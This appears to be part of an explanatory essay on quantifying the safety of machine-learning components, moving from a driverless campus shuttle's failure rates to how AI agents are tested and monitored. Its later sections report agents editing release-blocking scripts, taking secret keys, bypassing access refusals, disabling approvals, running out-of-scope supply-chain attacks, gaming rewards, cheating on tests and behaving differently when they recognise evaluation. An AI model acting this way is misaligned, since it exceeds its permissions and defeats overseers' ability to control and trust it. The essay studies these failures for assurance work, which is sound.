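Both safeguards fail together in about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, ten times the figure the makers got by multiplying the averages. With brake failures included and one encounter every 10 hours, the shuttle fails to stop about once in 94,000 hours. The acceptance criterion is one failure in 500,000 hours, so the shuttle fails about five times as often as permitted, even though every frequency in the original table was correct.

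The size of the error follows from a general rule:

average of a product = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is positive when two safeguards tend to be weak in the same situations. It is zero if the backup works equally well everywhere, however much the detector's performance varies. A stop function that failed in 2 percent of cases in all weather would fail twice as often on average as the present one, but it would cut joint failures by about four-fifths.

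If the university suspends the service on rainy nights, the shuttle fails to stop about once in 2 million hours and comfortably meets the criterion. To keep it running in the rain, the makers would have to reduce either the detector's miss rate on rainy nights from 5.05 to about 0.75 percent or the stop function's failure rate from 20 to about 3 percent, according to the formula.

The calculation still assumes that the two safeguards fail independently *within* rainy nights, which may also be wrong. Suppose the rain is heavy in a fifth of rainy-night encounters, and that in heavy rain the detector misses 20 percent of people and the stop function fails 60 percent of the time. In lighter rain, the figures are 1.3 and 10 percent. The averages for rainy nights are unchanged, but both safeguards fail together in 2.5 percent of those encounters instead of 1 percent.

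The makers can check whether the two safeguards fail independently by running them together on a wet track at night, since separate tests would not show how often both fail at once. In 1,900 staged encounters, they should expect about 19 joint failures if the safeguards fail independently and about 48 if the failures follow the heavy-rain pattern.

The shuttle could also meet an overall limit without becoming any safer on rainy nights. If fewer than about 1 in 675 encounters happened on rainy nights, the shuttle would meet its criterion while still failing to brake for about 1 in 100 of the people it met on those nights. The university could lower the share of rainy-night encounters that far by adding daytime trips.

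A second limit, on the failure rate in each situation, closes the loophole. The makers might cap the rate in any situation at ten times the permitted average, or one failure in 5,000 encounters. Two existing criteria could form such a pair. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes one from French railway law, under which a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The other, minimum endogenous mortality, forbids any significant increase in risk to the people with the lowest natural death rate.

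### From a safety target to a model's error rate

Aviation engineers routinely divide a tolerable failure rate among the parts of an aircraft, but they have done so only for hardware. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the practice to a neural network. His example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene ahead, and the network looks for the sign in each image.

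1. **Severity.** The pilots are already watching for signs, so a failure of the warning counts as minor. Guidance for civil aircraft allows minor failures up to once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Allocation.** A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts. The sign recogniser may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or 1 in 5,000.
3. **Voting.** The recogniser examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least 6 of them. It fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
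4. **Error rate per image.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the recogniser fails with probability

   Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

This reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p ≤ 0.1.
5. **Test size.** He wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012. By a standard inequality, he needs ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or about 26,400, independent images.

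A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can thus be part of a system that is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000. The derivation gives developers a reason for choosing a particular test score as their target, and most published targets lack such a reason.

The weak step is the assumption that the images are independent. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the assumed reaction time and braking leave about 1.2 seconds to recognise a sign from 85 metres away. Twelve images taken in that time show the same sign in the same light. Suppose the network always misses one sign in ten, perhaps because the paint has faded, and always recognises the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the system misses 10 percent of signs, 500 times the permitted share.

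Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He uses the binomial formula only to set the requirements, and says that developers must verify them on realistic image sequences. The original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore matters most. Under the zero-failure bound, checking that limit would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss. Pai also says his requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false detections.

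### From measured errors to a system's failure rate

Dong and colleagues cover more of the chain in a revised version of the study credited earlier to Zhao, Huang and colleagues. They begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each flow of data in a system were missing, late or wrong. They link each cause to its consequences, turn the links into a fault tree, and use the tree to set a target for the learned component. They then measure whether the component meets it.

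Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. One row of the HAZOP concerns a wrong value passing from object detection to obstacle avoidance. A misclassified object could make the vehicle steer erratically, come too close to the equipment or hit it. The suggested protections include a minimum reliability for the classifier and a rule to keep the greatest safe distance when the classifier is uncertain.

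For the measurement, Dong and colleagues divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate

misclassification rate = sum over all cells of (share of use × error rate in the cell)

The method has the same structure as the shuttle's formula, but its cells are much smaller than "rainy nights". Each cell should be small enough that everything in it has the same correct label. Nobody has to name the cells, so the method does not need a list of weather conditions or kinds of pedestrian.

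Dong and colleagues demonstrate their method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and railway signalling. The task is to put an upper limit on the probability that a classifier will misclassify its next input. The inputs are points in a square instead of camera images, and the two classes can be thought of as red and green signals. Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells. Counting all cells equally gives an error rate of 0.30 percent. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it gives 0.49 percent, because the errors lie near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs fall.

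That result calls for caution because the classifier's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8 percent, more than three times as high, although test points that represent real use should estimate the same quantity. One possible reason is that the method uses the classifier's own votes to decide the right answer in cells that contain no data, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as correct. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption if there are regions where the model performs very badly, which are the regions that matter most for safety.

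The published upper limit, which also rounds to 0.49 percent, looks too low as well. Applying the study's formula to its published variance of 0.000004 gives an upper limit of about 0.88 percent.

Photographs are harder because they have too many cells to examine them all. The researchers compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the underwater vehicle), use these to estimate how common such images are, and test a random sample of cells. They also tried the method on a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Training meant to make the robot's detector more robust to small image changes reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, so the researchers warn that such training can make a component less reliable overall.

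For the underwater vehicle, no number links the fault tree to the measurements. Dong and colleagues propose deriving the safety target from the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that few data exist on it. They also list problems that would affect a camera on a train just as much: estimating how often each kind of image will occur, determining the correct answer for unlabelled images, and finding rare errors with a limited number of tests.

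### Keeping a separate record for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses situations that people can name, such as fog at dawn. It keeps a separate success record for each situation and updates it while the component runs in the field. The component can run in "shadow mode", processing real data without controlling the vehicle.

They applied it to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They measured recall, the share of labelled people that the detector found.

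| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

These figures include every labelled person in every image, even distant and half-hidden ones, so they are not comparable with the shuttle's misses per encounter. The problem in fog is not visible in the pooled recall, but 22 people are too few to measure it precisely. The 95 percent interval for recall in fog runs from roughly 8 to 45 percent.

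The last two columns come from simple formulas. With r successes in n observations, and a = 0.5 as the assumed recall before any data,

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

estimated recall = (r + 2a) / (n + 2)

The starting assumption, a, hardly affects the clear-day estimate. In fog, changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. In the most extreme case, the detector missed the only truck it met on a foggy night, and the formula gives an estimated recall of 0.33. Herd and colleagues rightly prefer this to claiming a recall of exactly zero from one truck, but it is not a cautious estimate, because it comes almost entirely from the assumed a of 0.5. Conservative Bayesian inference would require a less favourable starting assumption.

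Herd and colleagues then combine the results for each situation into one overall estimate of recall. This estimate equals the pooled recall of 0.653 because they take each situation's share from the same images. Its uncertainty is about 21 times as large, because it reflects the limited testing in some situations and uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

An engineer can use the separate records to decide whether to improve the model, when recall is low and uncertainty is small, or to run more tests or impose a temporary restriction, when uncertainty is high. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the method estimated the rates correctly after 5,000 cycles. However, the simulation assumed that the system always identified its situation correctly.

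The shuttle's field records can also undercount detector misses. The makers learn of a miss when the lidar stop function intervenes. On rainy nights that function fails in a fifth of cases, so about a fifth of the detector's misses, those in which the shuttle did not brake, would leave no record unless someone reviewed the video.

### Combining evidence of different kinds

A failure rate measured in tests may differ from the rate in use. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes to narrow this gap with several kinds of evidence, each tied to a step in the chain from cause to harm. For example, limited training data leave a functional insufficiency in the model, a triggering condition turns it into a wrong output, and the output causes harm if nothing corrects it.

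| Burton's kind of evidence | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Failures to stop in representative trial runs |
| Tests of specific weaknesses | Miss rates on wet asphalt, in fog and for partly hidden people |
| Measures during operation | Share of the detector's misses that the stop function catches |
| Measures during design | More training images from rainy nights, or no service in the rain |

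Burton calls the step from this evidence to a claim about real use a "leap of faith", which developers should make as small as possible. His framework requires them to show how many errors of each class are caught by the measures used during operation. The shuttle example shows why a single figure is not enough. Multiplying the averages gives a catch rate of 99 percent for the shuttle's stop function, but the function catches only 80 percent of misses on rainy nights, when most misses with no backup occur.

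Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector resembles an FMEA, with columns for the error, its cause, and the measures against it during design and operation. Software can often filter out a detection that appears in one image and vanishes in the next, but it has nothing to filter when the detector never reports a pedestrian. Burton accepts that some missed detections may have no effective protection during operation, so more must be done during design to prevent them. He suggests training the model to miss fewer people even if it then raises more false alarms.

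Looking inside a network can add to the list of situations. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) examined a pedestrian detector that had to recognise partly hidden people. They searched for parts of the network that respond to the lower half of the body, then covered that half in 383 test images. For the ten parts they report, the share of people who triggered a response fell from 80–85 percent to 5–25 percent.

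The researchers treat this as a sign that a test set can miss a systematic weakness, such as too much reliance on legs. It is only a sign, because they had chosen those parts of the network for their response to the lower body, so a fall was to be expected. In one of their examples, the network also still found a woman whose lower half they had covered. The shuttle's makers could measure whether their detector has this weakness by staging encounters with people behind low walls and prams. If the detector missed more of these people, the makers would add "legs hidden" to the formula as a situation.

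Burton and colleagues also list the conditions a test set must meet before it can support a claim. It must be able to expose the relevant faults and must represent real use. Its results must correlate with performance in use and extend to inputs outside the set, including those that fail for unknown reasons. An ordinary test set is best at revealing faults on realistic images, but it probably shares the biases of the training data. Even a representative set may contain no example of a rare, critical case.

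### From a hazard to a set of images

Developers still have to turn a requirement such as "miss at most 0.75 percent of people on rainy nights" into data and tests. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides them through this in six stages. They define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and put it into service. At each stage they produce evidence and an argument that they still meet the requirements from the previous stage.

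For the shuttle, the chain might look like this.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most one failure to stop per 500,000 hours |
| Detector | Misses at most 0.75 percent of people on rainy nights |
| Data | Images of wet asphalt after dark, in light and heavy rain, with children, cyclists and wheelchair users |
| Test | 400 staged rainy-night encounters without a miss, kept out of training |

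Under AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Balancing the data can make them less representative of real use. If rainy nights make up 1 percent of the training images, the detector may learn little about them, so the makers may want to raise that share to 20 percent. But an average miss rate for the campus must still weight each condition by its share on the campus.

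ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers similar topics. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, from safety requirements and data to architecture, testing and the final argument. While it was being prepared, Burton proposed that it refer to a causal model of safety.

A chain like this lets a reviewer trace the reason for the test's 400 encounters back to the danger to a person in the shuttle's path. It also shows how changing one figure changes the others. If tests revealed that the stop function fails in 40 percent of rainy-night cases instead of 20, the detector's limit would fall to about 0.37 percent and the test would need about 800 encounters. But if nobody had recognized that rain affects the lidar, the shuttle could meet every requirement below the first row and still be too dangerous.

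### Guarding the learned part

Engineers can try to depend less on the learned component instead of proving more about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore favour architectures in which simpler systems guard the learned ones. Ideally, engineers can verify these guards to a high standard with conventional methods.

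The lidar stop function is such a guard. Its distance rule is short enough to specify fully and check on a test bench. To support the shuttle's safety claim without the detector, the function could fail in no more than 1 in 53,000 encounters. A better detector would then make the ride smoother, but the safety claim would not depend on it, so the makers could retrain the detector without redoing the safety argument.

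The guard currently fails in 1 of every 100 encounters. Proving its program correct would not remove its weakness in rain, which comes from how the laser pulses travel, not from the rule. A guard needs the same situation-by-situation analysis as the component it protects.

A simple guard also tends to trigger unnecessarily. The stop function brakes as firmly for a plastic bag as for a child, and abrupt stops can injure standing passengers. Engineers who try to reduce false alarms may weaken the protection, as Uber's did with the one-second braking delay. The makers should therefore include injuries from unnecessary stops in their analysis and weigh them against the harm from collisions when choosing the stopping distance.

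Some hazards have no simple guard. A distance sensor can detect a school bus, but not whether its lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. No short rule can check whether a program has overlooked a tumour in a mammogram. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard often needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, and suggest ways to limit reliance on it, such as diverse components and small, well-defined operating domains.

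Replacing the lidar with a second learned detector brings back the problem of common causes. Suppose the shuttle had two detectors, each with the present miss rates, and no lidar. Multiplying their average miss rates would predict one failure to stop in 5 million hours. The calculation by situation gives one in about 374,000 hours, which does not meet the criterion. Even this figure assumes that the detectors fail independently within each situation, which is doubtful if they were trained on the same images.

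Changing the surroundings can be easier than building a guard that can interpret them. A school bus could announce by radio that children are boarding, and a car could check that message with a few lines of conventional code. Many railways already send signals to the driver's cab electronically, so a train does not need a camera to read them. But a driverless train would still have to detect a person or a fallen tree on the track, because neither sends a message.

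### Situations that nobody listed

The combined formula adds up only the situations included in it. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate omits conditions that nobody has encountered or imagined, a limitation of all scenario-based methods.

In the shuttle example, even a very small gap of this kind would matter. If the shuttles don't run on rainy nights, the known failures account for about a quarter of the permitted rate. A single unlisted situation that always defeats both safeguards would take up the rest if it occurred in 1 in 67,000 encounters. At that frequency, the fleet of 50 shuttles would meet it about once every three years.

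Performance data can put an upper limit on this risk even when its cause is unknown. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk from unlisted situations fits within the remaining allowance, the fleet would need to run for about 2 million hours, or roughly nine years, without failing to stop in any such situation. A better guard, such as a stop function that reacts to any object, would help sooner because it does not depend on anyone having anticipated the object.

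### Too many situations and too little data

Dividing the operating domain more finely makes each rate more meaningful but leaves less evidence for it. Ten yes-or-no conditions combine into 1,024 situations that do not overlap. The makers would need almost 2 million staged encounters to run 1,900 in each situation, which would take nearly four years of nonstop testing at one encounter a minute.

Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, in which related situations share data. If rain doubles the miss rate by day, for example, the makers might use such a model to infer a similar effect at night. This saves a lot of testing, but it works least well where conditions interact, as wet asphalt and headlights do. The makers can use the failure analysis to help decide where sharing is safe. They might pool cloudy and sunny days, because nobody can suggest why the safeguards would perform differently,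 and separately test any combination that could affect both the camera and the lidar.

Misfiled results can also easily distort a record that contains little data. Herd and colleagues moved some of their clear-day results into the record for fog, to imitate a system that misjudges the weather. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce false precision. Their published counts suggest that false precision can occur in rare situations. If only 1 percent of the clear-day results ended up in the fog record, estimated recall in fog would double from 0.25 to about 0.51. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the wrong estimate look more reliable.

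### Circumstances the system cannot recognise

A ban on driving on rainy nights protects people only if the shuttle can detect when the ban applies. On the figures above, the ban has to remove at least about 85 percent of rainy-night encounters for the shuttle to meet its criterion. A rain sensor and a clock might achieve that easily if falling rain causes the misses. If the cause is headlights reflecting off wet asphalt, the danger continues after the rain has stopped, when the sensor reports dry weather. The makers would need to find out which of the two causes the misses before they could choose the right sensor.

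Other circumstances have no obvious sensor to detect them. The detector may do badly at detecting people in dark clothes against a dark background, but the shuttle would have to detect the person first to recognise that situation. Burton lists methods that warn when an input is unlike the training data or when a model's uncertainty is high. These methods can help, but each has its own miss rate, which may rise in the same conditions as the detector's.

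If the shuttle cannot recognise a dangerous circumstance, a rule that restricts its operation cannot exclude that circumstance. The circumstance must stay in the formula with its full share of encounters, and the makers must either reduce one of the failure rates or restrict operation under a broader, recognisable condition. For example, they might run the shuttle only by day, or limit its speed at night so that the stop function works at short range.

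## Do these methods work for general-purpose AI agents?

The makers of the campus shuttle can take it off the road when it rains, where it performs poorly, because it does one job in one place. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code, to carry out whatever task a user describes. The same model may reconcile invoices for one customer and repair a website for another.

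Unlike the shuttle's makers, who list the roads, speeds and weather it can operate in, the developer of a general-purpose model can forbid some uses but cannot list the permitted ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case covers a system "in a given context", so someone must specify the context before a safety case can be made for a general-purpose model.

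The operational profile is also less stable. Users change it whenever they find a new use for the agent, and attackers change it on purpose. An attacker who finds a request that makes the agent misbehave will repeat it and may share it. The agent's weaknesses therefore affect which requests it receives, whereas a shuttle's poor handling of rain has no effect on how often it rains.

Even a low failure rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from an earlier 96.23 percent. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for a 95 percent chance of succeeding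 at least once.

### Ten million tasks a day

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure. Under the zero-failure bound, its developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, that claim still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million test tasks without a failure.

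The developer needs a separate limit for each kind of failure, because deleting ten thousand customer databases a day would be far more harmful than misfiling ten thousand invoices.

The same volume makes measurement faster once the agent is in service. The shuttle fleet needs about seven years to check its permitted rate. Checking a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million tasks, which an agent handling 10 million tasks a day would complete in about seven hours. This helps only if someone notices each failure, and the failures will already have affected real customers.

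### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request may produce a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. Evaluators ordinarily submit each request once and count the bad answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

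This extracts information from a test in which nothing went wrong, because some questions came closer to a bad answer than others. Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, they expect it to follow

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

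They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. An invented case shows how the forecast works.

| Number of questions (n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, so the exponent halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold. A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no bad answer. But if users ask 100,000 questions, the developer should expect about one of them to produce a bad answer at least 10% of the time.

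To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of only the highest. These are the average errors, converted from logarithms to factors.

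| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 questions | 20 | 320 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but an average error of a factor of 50 is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these misses made little difference in absolute terms. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the extreme-value method made them in only 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

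In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding being switched off. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer with an average error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 in cases where no instructions in the test had yet made the misaligned answer the likelier one, which is when developers most need a forecast. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open situations.

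The forecasts never extend across more than a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. A forecast based on a test of 1,000 questions would therefore cover at most one million, and an agent handling 10 million tasks a day would pass that number in under two and a half hours. The forecasts also assume that later questions resemble those in the test, which will not be true when attackers adapt to the model.

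### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI worked on the operational profile in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. The researchers used the share of replies that showed a given misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release.

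Williams and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.4 with 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had changed the method after the model's release. They also went back over earlier releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

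Predicting the rates was harder. On average, the replays were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

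Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, not from changes in what users asked for. If the replay software had matched the real service perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the replay software but cannot control what users ask.

Replays still cannot reveal behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent. At 10 million tasks a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost 300 times a day.

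### What the measured rates show

Developers and government institutes now measure how often models fail in specific ways. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor sorted any misbehaviour into 11 categories and graded its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

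The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 in 34 tasks (0.063 percent) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 73 (0.135 percent). It flagged neither at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Under the zero-failure bound, the absence of level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks supports an upper limit of about 1 flag in 18,000 tasks, or 550 flags a day at 10 million tasks a day. Although Astra had fewer flags in total than its predecessor, the monitor flagged it more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

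Rates this low depend heavily on the monitor. If it wrongly flagged only 1 acceptable task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false flags, which would account for most of the 34 flags Astra received. Monitors also miss misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in July 2026 that every model it tested had tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, such figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

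On 28 September 2026, AISI published results on a more serious failure. It gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and counted how often they attacked software suppliers outside the scope of the task. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

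The 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often Astra would carry out such attacks when working for a customer, because the test conditions were far from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so the attacks reached no real system. However, AISI designed the test after models had attacked real open-source projects, so the behaviour is not an artefact of simulation.

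The rate also depends strongly on the instructions. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra in AISI's test, 60 of 499 samples, or 12 percent, perhaps because of a different version of the test or a different way of counting. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the rate fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent. If one task in ten had the less explicit instructions and the rest had the more explicit ones, the average would be about 1.6 percent. Applying the result to real work therefore requires knowing how carefully users write their instructions.

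It also applies to only one version of the model. By December 2026, AISI was already testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Sampling works only if the system behaves the same way in the sample as it does elsewhere. Unlike a hydraulic hose, a language model can detect signs that its test environment is artificial, and its behaviour may depend on them.

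Researchers look for signs that a model suspects a test in the reasoning text it produces before it acts. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent. The figure for the original tasks was 0.76 percent, although several different models had carried those out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in its own scenarios Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6 percent at the highest.

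In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model often recognised the tests and there had been little time for testing.

A developer can try to correct for test recognition by excluding the affected tests. When OpenAI did this with the coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than its predecessor. This is a useful check on the comparison, but it excludes only the cases in which the model stated its suspicion that it was being tested.

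An agent can also recognise that it is being tested mainly in the tests that matter most. Suppose one task in 1,000 gives an agent the chance to do serious damage, and in real use the agent does that damage in one in 20 of those tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, that makes 500 serious failures a day. If the agent recognises every test of this kind but no others, and behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the developer will record no serious failures even after a billion tests, although the agent will have recognised only 0.1 percent of them.

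The bias can also go the other way, because a model may be careless if it wrongly believes its environment is simulated. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other developers had incorrectly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in earlier incidents. Astra's reasoning in AISI's test also often raised the possibility of a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. A developer therefore doesn't know whether to adjust a measured rate up or down.

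More realistic tests are the best available remedy. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned testing about as often in replayed chat conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional tests. Tasks with tools are harder to imitate. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real record of a coding task from a pair that included Astra's simulated one, the model chose the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

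### Listing what an agent can do

Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that FMEA and fault trees come from industries where engineers build to precise specifications and can identify hazards systematically. But developers discover a large language model's abilities only after training it. As with the shuttle's detector, analysts can still list a model's outputs and trace their effects.

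An agent's most important outputs are its actions. OpenAI describes four level 3 cases from the replayed coding tasks, and these cases fit easily into an FMEA worksheet. The last column lists a possible safeguard for each case, one that does not depend on the model's judgement.

| Task | What Astra did | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate duplicate notifications | Took a service's secret key and used it to read messages | Store keys where the agent's account cannot read them |
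| Release urgent changes from an unreviewed branch | Edited the script that blocked such releases | Keep the rule where the agent cannot edit it |
| Add fake users to a test workspace | Wrote directly to the database after the normal route refused access | Give the agent no administrator rights |
| Set up an hourly helper to repair code | Gave the helper every available permission and turned off approvals | Have a person approve new permissions |

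STPA also suits agents well because it focuses on dangerous commands. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead. An analyst who had drawn the control structure would have asked what happens if a request for approval gets a wrong answer or reaches nobody. The same question applies to Waymo's remote assistants. In both cases, the system could wait until someone with the right information answers.

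These methods work best when the agent's permissions are narrow. A shop might in effect give an agent an operating domain by letting it read orders and issue refunds of up to £50, with a daily limit of £2,000, and blocking everything else. The shop then knows it can lose at most £2,000 a day in refunds, whatever makes the agent issue them, without having to estimate a failure rate.

An agent that can run code on a company's computers is much harder to analyse. A single tool can do almost anything its account permits, so analysts have to list everything the account can reach. Several harmless steps may also combine into a dangerous sequence. Many customers want agents because of this freedom, so developers cannot always solve the problem by narrowing permissions.

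Past incidents help fill the list, and AISI considers them a valuable source of new tests. But it warns that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls how to do this an open technical question.

### Safety cases for models that keep changing

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they consider those models safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, which matters because a model can do damage before release. In July 2026, for example, agents taking part in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

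Some safety arguments claim that the model is unable to do a particular kind of harm. This avoids the problem of rare failures, because a model that cannot break into a network will not do so however often someone asks. But the claim can quickly stop being true as models improve. In another of AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to take over a well-defended simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The network had no security staff to respond, so this does not prove that GPT-6 Astra could break into a real company, but its developer can no longer use that test as evidence of inability. The developer then has to argue from safeguards and from how often the model misbehaves, which again requires measured rates.

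Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, offer templates that connect types of claim, argument and evidence. They address four recurring problems:

- developers discover new abilities and failures during testing
- evaluators have no agreed right answer to compare with
- the model changes after approval
- someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable

Lee and colleagues' case study is a program that helps a government evaluate tenders. When nobody knows which bid is best, its developers can argue that the program does no worse than the existing procedure. This argument resembles positive risk balance, but its baseline is weaker. Crash records at least show how often human drivers hurt people, whereas Lee and colleagues note that the procedure an AI system replaces may never have been formally certified.

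The templates would make an argument easier to inspect and update, and reviewers could see which claims depend on a test of an older model. But they cannot make up for missing evidence. For example, a template can have a field for the rate of severe failures in real use, but the developer has no reliable number to enter if the model detects the tests.

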